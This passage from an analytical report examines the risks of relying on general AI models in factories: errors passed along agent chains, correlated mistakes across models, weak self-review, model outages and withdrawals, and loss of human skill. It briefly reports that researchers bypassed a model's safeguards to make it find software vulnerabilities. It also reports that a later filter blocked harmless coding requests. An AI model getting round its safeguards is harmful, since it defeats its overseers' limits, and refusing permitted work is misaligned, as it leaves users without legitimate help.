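The third row is the most likely to cause argument. A supporter could call an automatic comparison just another tool, while a critic could answer that knowing what to compare is the skill in question, and that whoever programmed the comparison supplied it. The espresso test helps here because it assesses the agent's choice of measurements separately from its final answer.

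### The cost of the extra tools

If good tools would fix most failures, the dispute is partly about the cost of providing them. Someone has to describe the kiln's sensors, install the second one, decide how far their readings may differ and build a simulator that matches the kiln. A general model that needs all this for each new task may still be worth having, but it would save much less than a model that could start work immediately.

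Algoryx, a Swedish simulation company, plans to develop foundation models for controlling heavy machines and robots, but still expects to need data from specific machines. In Elektroniktidningen's *Algoryx vill bygga grundmodeller för den fysiska världen*, its chief executive, Kenneth Bodin, says developers can train a general model on video and approximate physics. But to fine-tune it for safe and precise control, they need signals from real machines or very accurate simulations of the machines it will run. Algoryx sells such simulations, so it has an interest in making this claim, though it also has an interest in general models succeeding. Bodin says there are still very few genuinely AI-controlled machines on the market.

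Zhang, Zhang and colleagues propose automating some of the preparation. When a plant introduces a product, a fine-tuned language model would read the process documents and design files and put the steps, parts and settings into a knowledge graph, a structured store of facts that a planning model can consult. The plant would then have task-specific knowledge without an engineer typing it in. But the first planning failure they list in their own review is in extracting a process from documents. Fine-tuning may solve this, but a plant would want to check the extracted facts, at least at first, which would add work for each product.

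### What test could settle the dispute

The main question is whether people can predict a model's performance on an untested task from its performance on tested ones. A model can be predictable without being perfect. Plant operators could plan around a model that succeeds 90% of the time on every kiln, but they would struggle with one that succeeds 99% of the time on most kilns and almost never on a few.

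In a fair test, researchers would first fix the model, its instructions and its standard tools, then use existing scores to predict its success rate at, say, 20 plants. The plants would choose the tasks, including some with unfamiliar machines, materials and sensors, and keep them secret from the developer. At each plant, the researchers would compare the model as supplied, the same model after engineers had set it up for the task, and the plant's present method. They would also record how many hours the setup took.

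Some runs would need hidden faults like the one in the kiln, and others would need healthy equipment. Otherwise, an agent that always reported a faulty sensor would get full marks. The researchers would have to publish results for each plant as well as the average.

The researchers could do most of this in simulation, where mistakes waste no timber. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues warn that existing simulators for robot AI do not reproduce the mix of sensors and controllers in a real factory well, so the researchers would have to repeat some of the tasks on real equipment.

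If the predictions were accurate even for the worst plants, supporters of the strict view would have good reason to accept general performance in place of some task-specific tests. If the predictions were right on average but individual plants varied widely, the operators of a new plant would have to run their own test to find out whether the prediction held there. A model that succeeded only after extensive setup could still be useful, but its supporters would have to compare the cost of that setup with the cost of the narrow models it was supposed to replace.

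## Whether one error spreads through every stage

A test at 20 plants would show how often a model fails at a single task, but a production order involves several tasks, each starting from the result of the one before. If the model makes a mistake early on, it can carry out the later stages correctly and still produce a bad part.

### A misread tolerance

In this invented example, a customer orders an aluminium housing with a bore for a ball bearing 40 mm across. The order allows the bore to be up to 0.025 mm wider than 40 mm, so that the bearing fits closely, but the model reads 0.025 as 0.25.

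| Stage | With the right tolerance | After the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing | Bore of 40.000–40.025 mm | Bore of 40.000–40.250 mm |
| Process plan | A rough cut, then a fine one | One rough cut |
| Machine code | Ends with a slow finishing pass | Has no finishing pass |
| Inspection plan | Reject anything above 40.025 mm | Reject anything above 40.250 mm |

The finished bore measures 40.12 mm, which passes inspection but leaves the bearing loose enough to rattle in the housing. Comparing the four documents wouldn't reveal the error, because they all agree. Fixed limits on the machine wouldn't help either, because every cut is safe for the machine to make.

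The danger of a mistake depends on the stage where it starts. If the model had drawn the bore correctly but left the finishing pass out of the machine code, the inspection plan would still have contained the right limit and the inspector would have rejected the part. The phone stand's mistake was more dangerous because the shallow front lip was already in the design and each later agent kept it.

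With separate teams, a process planner who has fitted bearings would probably ask why this bore has such a loose tolerance. A quality engineer who wrote the inspection plan from the customer's order rather than the drawing would get the right limit. But handovers also create mistakes. Someone mistypes a value as 0.25 on a job card, or a machinist works from last month's drawing. A model that passes its own data from stage to stage avoids some of these. Research on industrial agents has not established whether handovers in a typical plant remove more errors than they add.

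### Planted errors in a chain of agents

The most direct measurements of errors passed from one stage to the next come from finance. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that extracted figures from company filings, calculated changes and ratios, wrote a report and reviewed it. They altered 346 figures after the first stage and tracked them through the later stages. GPT-4o, asked to flag suspicious claims without seeing the correct figures, detected 72.0% of the errors after the first stage but only 50.9% after the last.

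The errors became harder to find because they changed form. A wrong cost produced a wrong growth rate, which then led to a sentence about rising costs. The reviewing agent had no access to the filings, so it could only check whether the report was internally consistent. An inspector who has the drawing but not the customer's order is similarly limited.

Singh and Pawar then tested where to put the checks, using a program that compared figures with the correct ones. The share of planted errors that survived to the final report was 60.7% with no checks, 58.4% with a check at the end, and 16.2% with a check at every handover. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of early checks, because nobody could correct the errors that the final check flagged, whereas a factory inspector who finds a defective housing can scrap it. The program also had all the correct figures, while a plant has them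 only for what the customer specified.

The first handover still looks like the best place to start checking, since a check there alone caught 75.4% of the errors. For the housing, that would mean comparing the drawing with the order before anyone cuts metal. But in about a third of the cases where a check caught an error, the next agent dropped the wrong figure without supplying the right one.

Dividing the work among agents can introduce new failures. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that each agent sees only part of the situation, and that agents that work well alone may not work well together. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises a study by Pan and colleagues, in which human experts examined 150 tasks across five multi-agent frameworks and found 14 kinds of failure. Clearer roles and better coordination were not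 enough to solve them. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a larger data set by Cemri and colleagues, with more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks. It groups 14 kinds of failure into poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results.

These lists can help engineers decide what to monitor, but they don't show how often a factory's agents would fail. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, draws its categories only from runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't give a failure rate.

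### How much a shared blind spot costs

Some illustrative arithmetic shows why the checker's independence matters. Suppose that design, process planning and machine programming each have a 2% chance of introducing a serious error, independently of one another. The share of jobs with at least one such error is:

1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

An independent checker that misses 10% of errors would reduce a 6% error rate to 0.6%. Suppose instead that the checker uses the same model and can't detect 30% of the errors because it would have made them too. It would miss those and 10% of the rest, or 37% in total, which would leave an error rate of about 2.2%.

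| Final check | Errors missed | Jobs with a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5.9% |
| Independent checker | 10% | 0.6% |
| Checker on the same model | 37% | 2.2% |
| Same model, but it catches every error it can see | 30% | 1.8% |

The last row shows that catching every visible error would lower the rate of bad parts only from 2.2% to 1.8%. A plant that wants fewer bad parts should therefore look for a different kind of check before improving the one it has.

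Safety engineers call this problem common-cause failure, which means that one cause defeats several parts or checks at once although they were meant to be independent. Two pressure sensors on the same pipe can both fail if the pipe blocks. A common way to model this is to assume that a fraction β of each part's failures also affects the other part. If each part fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is roughly:

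β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

Two sensors that each fail one time in 100 would both fail only once in 10,000 times if they were independent. If 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause they share (β = 5%), both fail about once in 1,700 times, mostly because of that shared cause. Engineers commonly use values of β from about 1% to 10% for hardware. Two copies of the same program are worse, because a programming mistake is present in both. A model that checks its own work probably falls between redundant hardware and duplicate programs, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next.

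### Why multiplying success rates misleads

Another popular calculation can understate how often long workflows succeed. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But this treats every mistake as final. If agents notice and repair nine out of ten mistakes before moving on, the effective success rate per step is 99.9%, and the chance of completing all 100 steps rises to about 90%. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly across jobs. If they all fell in the same 1% of difficult jobs, the other 99% would finish without a mistake.

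Researchers have started to replace the single multiplication with models of how agents handle a wrong input. In *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), an agent may reject, revise or adopt a wrong input, and the forecast depends on where the error enters, how the agents are connected and which agent's output counts. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes tracking whether later agents correct, weaken, preserve or amplify a planted claim. In Singh and Pawar's chain, 39% of the planted errors did not reach the final report, even without checks.

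Multiplying the miss rates of successive checks can also overestimate how many errors they catch together. Singh and Pawar's three handover checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of errors respectively. If those misses were independent, the checks would together catch about 89% of errors. They actually caught 76.9%, hardly more than the 75.4% caught by the first check alone. All three used the same program, so an error in a form that it couldn't match at the first check was likely to escape the later ones too.

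So the 37% figure is a poor forecast for a job in which agents get useful feedback, such as a failed simulation. In the housing example, agents get no feedback until the customer complains, so a forecast that relies on them repairing errors would be inaccurate.

### Models that review their own work

A plant might ask the model to check its own drawing. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this kind of checking by giving 14 models the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. On average, the models corrected the mistake 64.5% less often when it appeared to be their own. They often had the knowledge to correct it but didn't use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the difference.

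That remedy worked on mistakes that Tsui had planted. But when models had made mistakes themselves and left them uncorrected, presenting these as someone else's work led the models to catch only 4.3% to 10.8%. The 14 models also answer without extended reasoning. Tsui found far more examples of self-correction in the training data for reasoning models, so newer models may well be better at correcting themselves.

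Starting a new conversation for the review has limited benefit. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms, a review in a new session reached 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a first review in the original session reached 27.1%, which is not clearly worse than the new session. Each kind of review found fewer than 30% of the planted errors on average, so the 10% miss rate in the calculation above would be far too low for a reviewer like this one.

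### Whether different models make different mistakes

If a model is weak at checking its own work, a model from another company could check it instead, but the two may make some of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

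Part of that agreement may come from faulty questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. But such questions were rare, and the correlation also appears in tasks without this kind of answer key.

Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 people write the same program separately and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several developers. In a million test cases, two or more of the 48 programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Similarly, a smudged or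 badly laid out tolerance on an order could mislead two different models in the same way.

Diversity still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in groups of three and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the groups had none. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. The share was below 30% when all the programs came from one model. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes using redundancy and consensus to make up for unreliable agents, but these results suggest that consensus among copies of one model would improve reliability much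 less than it would if their failures were independent.

Panels of models that judge other work have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

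9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. People often disagree about such sentences, so an error is less clear-cut here than a bore that is too wide. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar but somewhat better result, with ten judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. It also finds that changing the model family or prompt style does not remove the shared errors.

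Song's follow-up study, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), is probably the closest evidence for a plant because it tests reviewers on finished work. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. If a checker found 56.7% of the errors in the illustrative plant, the rate of bad jobs would fall from 5.9% to about 2.5%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The two reviews in the mixed pair were also among the better runs, and an automated program with known flaws decided which findings counted.

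Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. Using more accurate models can still reduce the number of serious errors. Suppose the error rate in the earlier arithmetic fell from 2% to 0.5% per stage, while the share of errors invisible to the checker doubled to 60%. About 1% of jobs would have a serious error after checking, compared with 2.2% before. But the checker would catch a smaller share of the errors, and operators who judged a plant's safety by how often two models agreed would be overconfident.

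### The same mistake in many plants

A customer worried about defects can buy the housing from two suppliers. This protects against a mistake by one supplier, but if both use the same model, both may misread the tolerance.

Suppose 50 plants each have a 2% chance of a certain serious mistake in a given year. If they fail independently, about one plant a year makes it. If they all use the same model and it fails everywhere or nowhere, the long-run average is still one plant a year, but it comes as 49 quiet years and one year in which all 50 fail. Insurers and customers can absorb the first pattern much more easily. (An outage at the model's supplier could also stop all 50 at once, without any error in the work.)

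Choosing different suppliers would help less than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. To study how shared judgements affect a whole market, Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of job applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would get an interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none, though some of them may have been correctly rejected as unsuitable. The industrial equivalent would be a part that every available supplier makes wrongly.

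One advantage of sharing a model is that the first plant to discover a mistake can warn the other 49, and a single correction may fix it at all 50. Fifty separate engineering teams would each have to find their own mistakes.

### Which checks are independent

Whether a check is independent depends on where it gets its idea of the right answer, as well as on what carries it out.

| Check on the housing | What it may inherit | Would it find the loose bore? |
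|---|---|---|
| Measuring the bore against the inspection plan | The wrong limit | No |
| Measuring the bore against the customer's order | Mistakes in the order | Yes |
| Fitting the actual bearing | Little, if it is the right bearing | Probably |
| A second model reviewing the drawing | The wrong drawing and shared blind spots | Perhaps |
| A second model reading the order separately | Ambiguity in the order and shared blind spots | Often |
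| Simulating the cut and comparing it with the drawing | The wrong drawing | No |

Physical measurement is arguably the most independent check, because a gauge doesn't share a language model's training. But it is independent only if people or separate software set the limits and calibrate the gauge. The agent in the X-ray mirror experiment had no control over the measurements, so it could not have hidden the 20% error in its first mirror. Measurement is least reliable for hidden defects, and for many parts the only conclusive test would destroy the part.

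A conventional simulator calculates the physics independently of the AI model, but it relies on the model's drawing for its inputs. It would therefore detect a tool about to hit a clamp, but not a bore that is the wrong size in the drawing. If engineers added the bearing that fits in the bore to the simulation, using dimensions from the bearing manufacturer's catalogue, the same software could reveal the loose fit.

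A different model is the least independent of the three but the cheapest and most flexible, and it can read both orders and drawings. It seems best to have it extract the tolerances from the order before it sees the first model's work, then have ordinary software compare them with the first model's. A person would then review any disagreement. Agreement would be weaker evidence than disagreement, particularly if the order was ambiguous.

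### The missing plant data

None of these studies measured how often design errors reach finished parts in a working factory, so the 30% used in the arithmetic could be far too high or too low for a real plant. A plant could estimate its own figure by inserting known mistakes into copies of real orders, keeping those copies out of production, and giving them to a checker that runs on the same model, a checker that runs on a different model and an experienced engineer. With 200 inserted mistakes, a measured share of 30% would be accurate to within about six percentage points.

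Tsui's results suggest that planted mistakes may be easier to find than natural ones, so the factory would also need to record every real defect, including the stage where it began, the check that found it and the earlier checks that missed it. It would need the same records from before it began using the model, because separate teams have also missed the same errors as each other. The most useful records would be those of parts that customers returned, since an error missed at every stage would not appear in any others.

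## What happens when the model changes or becomes unavailable

A plant can use records of past defects to predict future ones only while the model stays the same. If the plant rents its model, as Zheng and colleagues did for their phone stand, the developer largely decides whether the model changes.

A plant that relies on a rented model for design, planning and operation needs it to be available when an order arrives, to keep behaving as it did in the plant's tests, and to respond in time. Zhang notes that the response times of foundation-model agents are poorly bounded. A delay hardly matters when the model is planning the next day's work, but it could ruin a part if a robot is waiting for instructions while glue sets in two minutes.

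The plant also needs an affordable price and continued permission to use the model. Heavy demand can raise prices and reduce availability, and reaching a usage limit during the working day affects a factory in much the same way as the model breaking down. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's customers faced higher prices and increasingly tight usage limits before the company arranged to use a SpaceX data centre.

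AI developers have published accounts of several service interruptions and model changes. These affected programmers and other software users, not factories, so they are better evidence of how suppliers behave than of what an interruption would do to a plant.

### An outage

Plant staff usually notice a model outage at once. The damage depends on how far ahead the model has planned. If the powder-coating oven's PLC already has the temperature and baking time, it can finish the batch without the model. But if the model was supposed to choose the next temperature halfway through, the parts sit in a hot oven while staff wait for the model to come back.

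A supplier's average availability is not very informative because it does not show how long each outage lasts. If a supplier promises 99.5%, the model could be unavailable for about 44 hours a year, either in more than 500 interruptions of five minutes each or in a single one of nearly two days. A plant that prepares its plans a day ahead would barely notice the short interruptions, but the long one would stop production.

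Restarting after a lost connection can also be dangerous, because the machine may carry out the same command twice. If the connection fails just after the model sends a command to move a part 10 mm, the model may not receive confirmation that the part moved. Sending the command again could move the part 20 mm in total. The software therefore has to read the machine's position before it resumes.

### A silent loss of quality

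A model can also stay available while its answers get worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected its Claude models in August and early September 2025. The company attributes them to infrastructure bugs alone and says it never lowers quality because of heavy demand.

One fault sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests from 5 August. After Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers, that rose to 16% in the worst hour. Another fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third was in a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a chip. It could disrupt the choice of the next word, and the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

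Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first complaints seemed to reflect normal variation, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could examine. Willison (2025), a software developer who followed the incident, notes that some Sonnet 4 requests were affected for almost a month, and a fault in two larger models lasted 56.5 hours.

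In a plant, a format check would reject a recipe containing a Thai character, but it might accept a baking time of 12 minutes instead of 20, which would leave the coating on the parts soft.

Long workflows are more exposed to such faults. If an order takes 20 requests and a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, about 15% of orders are affected. If the fault affects 16% of requests, about 97% of orders are. But Anthropic's routing tended to send a user's later requests to the same server, so the fault was more concentrated than this calculation assumes. One plant could have had poor service on most of its orders while another was unaffected. Anthropic does not report how many of the affected answers were wrong.

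A plant could watch for such faults by giving the model 50 orders with known answers every day. But a fault in 0.8% of requests would have only a one-in-three chance of affecting any of the 50, and the routing might keep all of them on a healthy server. It would therefore help to record when and through which service the model made each plan. When Anthropic published its account on 17 September, a plant with such records could have traced every part it had planned since 5 August. Without them, it would have had to inspect all its stock or accept the risk.

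### A replacement version

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and set 14 October as the date for removing it from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* says the removal applies to subscribers. Developers can still use the model through OpenAI's API, which lets other software call it. According to *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию* (Jin, 2026), subscribers had to update saved settings, custom agents, scheduled tasks and scripts that named the old model.

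*永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, points out that GPT-5.5 lasted less than six months in these products. A plant that used it through a subscription and spent two months validating it would have had less than four months left to use it.

A replacement model can be better on average and still break a process that worked. Suppose the old model plans 95 of the oven's 100 regular parts correctly. The other five have deep recesses, and the plant has learned to send them to an engineer. The new model handles the recesses but makes mistakes on two thin, flat parts that the old model planned correctly.

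| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Parts planned correctly, out of 100 | 95 | 98 |
| Wrong plans that go to the engineer | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong plans that go straight to the oven | 0 | 2 |

The new model makes fewer mistakes, but the plant makes more bad parts, at least until it finds out which two plans are wrong.

Corrections for an old model's mistakes can also cause errors if they stay in place after the model is replaced. If the old model always set the baking time two minutes too short, engineers might have software add two minutes. A better model would choose the right time, and the software would then make it two minutes too long. In a similar case, Anthropic engineers added a workaround in December 2024 for a bug that sometimes dropped the model's most likely next word. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler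 fault it had been hiding.

A new version may also cost more. 新智元 argues that newer models use more "thinking tokens", the text a model generates while working out an answer, so forced upgrades raise customers' bills. This is plausible, but the effect depends on the price per token and how many tokens a plant's tasks need. If the price per token stayed the same and a new model used twice as many tokens, each plan would cost twice as much and probably take longer.

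### A withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using it, inside or outside the United States. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic says weaker models could also find. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

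Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Willison (2026) ran a script that called the model about once a minute. The calls worked until 9:59 pm, when they began to return an error recommending Claude Opus 4.8. A plant that used Fable 5 would have had less than five hours on a Friday evening to replace it.

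The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) counts the suspension as 19 days. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the resulting truce between the company and the government fragile.

When the service returned, Anthropic had also added a stricter safety filter, which flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging and sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic notifies users when this happens, but unless a plant's software reads the notice, a plant that had validated Fable 5 for debugging PLC code might get some of that code from a different model without realising it.

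The other withdrawals gave customers more time.

| Withdrawal | Notice | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Less than five hours | Other Anthropic models |
| GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and Codex | At least 27 days | Newer models, or GPT-5.5 through the API |
| GitHub Models | 29 days | Other Microsoft services |
| OpenAI models in Cursor | 76 days | Other developers' models, or a direct OpenAI account |

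On 30 July, GitHub ended GitHub Models, a service that gave programmers access to many companies' models (GitHub, 2026). It made no exception for active customers or for those who supplied their own access keys.

SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, bought the coding tool Cursor in August 2026. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced a plan to end Cursor's contract on 12 November, using a clause that allowed cancellation after a change of owner. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, and it would not supply Cursor with new models in the meantime.

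The cutoff never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new end date. On 2 December, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, the companies announced a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build. A factory in the same position would have had to choose in August between paying for a replacement it turned out not to need and counting on a deal.

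### Ways to reduce the dependence

The easiest precaution is to use a fixed version of the model through an API. A plant that did this would have avoided the October change to GPT-5.5. But this keeps only the model constant. The developer can still change the servers, as Anthropic did in August 2025, or the safety filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The developer can also retire the version later.

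A plant has more control with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for others to run on their own computers. No supplier can switch off a copy in the plant's server room, and the plant decides when to update it. But the plant has to buy the hardware and find faults itself. Anthropic's specialists took weeks to trace their bugs, and a small manufacturer running its own model might never notice a similar bug. The model may also be less capable than the best rented ones, though that matters only if it fails at the plant's own tasks.

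Having a second supplier helped protect Cursor, a programming tool, when OpenAI decided to pull its models. Cursor's chief executive put OpenAI's share of its AI traffic at about 5%, according to Gear Live's *OpenAI Is Pulling Its Models Out of Cursor* (2026). A programmer can choose another model from a menu and see whether the code runs, but a factory would have to validate the second model before an emergency and repeat the tests whenever either model changed.

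Two suppliers can also fail together. If each is unavailable 0.5% of the time and their outages are independent, both are down for about 13 minutes a year. If 10% of each one's outages come from a shared cause, such as the plant's internet connection, both are down for about four and a half hours a year. Buying the same model from two resellers provides even less protection, because a government order against the model would affect both. No one route to a model is always safer. Two of the three faults in 2025 did not affect customers who used Claude through outside cloud platforms, but in 2026 the cloud platforms got Fable 5 back later than Anthropic's direct customers.

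Plans stored in the plant could keep it running without any model. Once engineers have approved a recipe and the PLC holds its settings, the oven can repeat it during an outage or after the model is withdrawn. A plant that plans three days ahead has three days to deal with a problem, which would cover most short outages but not the loss of Fable 5 for more than two weeks. Stored plans help least in factories that make short runs of new parts, because staff would have to plan new orders by hand, if they still could.

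Contracts can require notice of changes, a minimum life for each version, prompt reports of quality faults and limits on price increases, but they can't oblige a supplier to ignore a government order. Cursor's experience also suggests that a manufacturer should check what happens to its contract if it is sold. OpenAI gave the longest notice in its contract, but 76 days would be too short for a plant that needs four months to validate a replacement. It may help for the manufacturer to contract directly with the model's supplier. OpenAI told Cursor's users that they could keep using its models in some features by supplying their own API keys, though GitHub's customers lost that option when the whole service closed.

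### Who keeps the know-how

A deeper concern is how much knowledge a plant would have left if its AI supplier disappeared. Zhang warns that industrial reasoning may move from in-house engineers to the few companies that can afford to train the most capable models. Over time, AI agents may accumulate what a factory has learned about past breakdowns, customers' odd requirements and particular suppliers. Zhang sees no good answer yet to who owns that memory or how a plant would transfer it to another system.

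An obvious objection to concerns about depending on an AI model is that factories already depend on outside companies for cloud computing, ERP software and control systems. Changing ERP supplier can take a large manufacturer years, and few plants could build their own programmable logic controllers. Zhang acknowledges this existing dependence but does not settle how dependence on an AI model would differ.

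Relying on a rented model seems to differ from relying on other industrial software in at least two ways. A PLC that the plant has bought keeps running the same program even if its maker goes out of business, whereas a rented model stops when the service does. A cloud ERP system has that weakness too, but it mostly records decisions that employees have made. If a model decides how to bake each part, the plant may have a list of temperatures and times without anyone there knowing why they work.

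A plant that depends on a model does not always lose knowledge. Zhang also suggests that agents could make local knowledge more useful, by giving each worker an agent to consult that can take the context into account. A plant can keep more of that knowledge by storing recipes, measurements and the reasons for each change in its own database, in a form that engineers and other models can read. But a model's written explanation may leave out what determined its choice, so the plant would still have to test whether its engineers, or a different model, could use those records to plan a new part.

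## Whether people can still check and take over

Recipes stored in a plant's own database help in an emergency only if someone there can still use them. All three views of the proposal rely on such people, whether to approve risky actions, judge the model's advice or plan orders by hand during a long outage.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about process plants such as chemical works, explains why automation can undermine the people it relies on. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the process and takes over when something goes wrong.

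Operators' skills deteriorate without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only watched an automated process for a long time may perform like a beginner. Operators also need more skill than normal when they take over, because they usually do so when something unusual is wrong.

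The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. Watching a screen is a poor substitute, because even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

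Bainbridge's operators supervised fixed control logic that engineers had designed, and designing it taught those engineers how the process worked. If a general model also does the design and planning, engineers lose the training that would help them judge its output. For example, an engineer might plan a thin, flat part badly, see the ruined coating, and learn that such parts overheat in the powder-coating oven. A new engineer who only receives finished plans would not make that mistake and learn from it. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Engineering departments could come to rely on their older engineers in the same way.

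Zhang wants people to keep setting the agents' goals and auditing their decisions, but leaves open how to retrain a process engineer for this role. Zhang also notes that existing standards for operator interfaces assume machines that behave predictably.

Planning is often less urgent than operating a plant, so people have more time to step in. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. An engineer with a day to correct a recipe is much better placed than an operator with two minutes to steady a reactor, provided the engineer still has the knowledge to do it.

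### Four different losses

People can stop being an effective check on a model in at least four ways.

| Loss | Example at the powder-coating oven | When the plant might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Experts lose skills (skill atrophy) | An engineer who once planned ten orders a day needs all morning for one | During a long outage |
| Novices never acquire the skills | A new engineer can follow a recipe but can't explain why it works | When the older engineers leave |
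| Unrecorded shop-floor knowledge disappears | Nobody remembers that one corner runs cold when the door seal wears | When parts from that corner start to peel |
| Reviewers approve too readily | An engineer who could recognise a wrong baking time approves it without looking | When a customer complains |

When an engineer approves a bad plan, managers could easily mistake a failure to check it for a lack of skill. They may order more training, but an engineer who didn't look at the plan may already have the necessary skill.

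### Evidence on experts

The best-known recent study of experts, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible polyps on the screen. The software was then on some days and off on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

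The result is worrying because each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, but AI may not be the cause. The total number of examinations, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the extra workload could explain the fall (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The patients also differed between the two periods, though the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination in both periods.

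Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They still did nearly half of their examinations without the software, and three months is a short time to lose a skill after an average of 27 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to such software become less focused and less motivated without it. The closest factory job is probably visual inspection, such as looking for cracks in castings with software that highlights them. The study is much weaker evidence about planning a production run.

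Research on airline pilots covers longer exposure to automation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, this was true even of pilots who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. Casner told Inside Science that well-learned hand-eye skills tend to last, whereas cognitive skills require people to stop and think about the situation.

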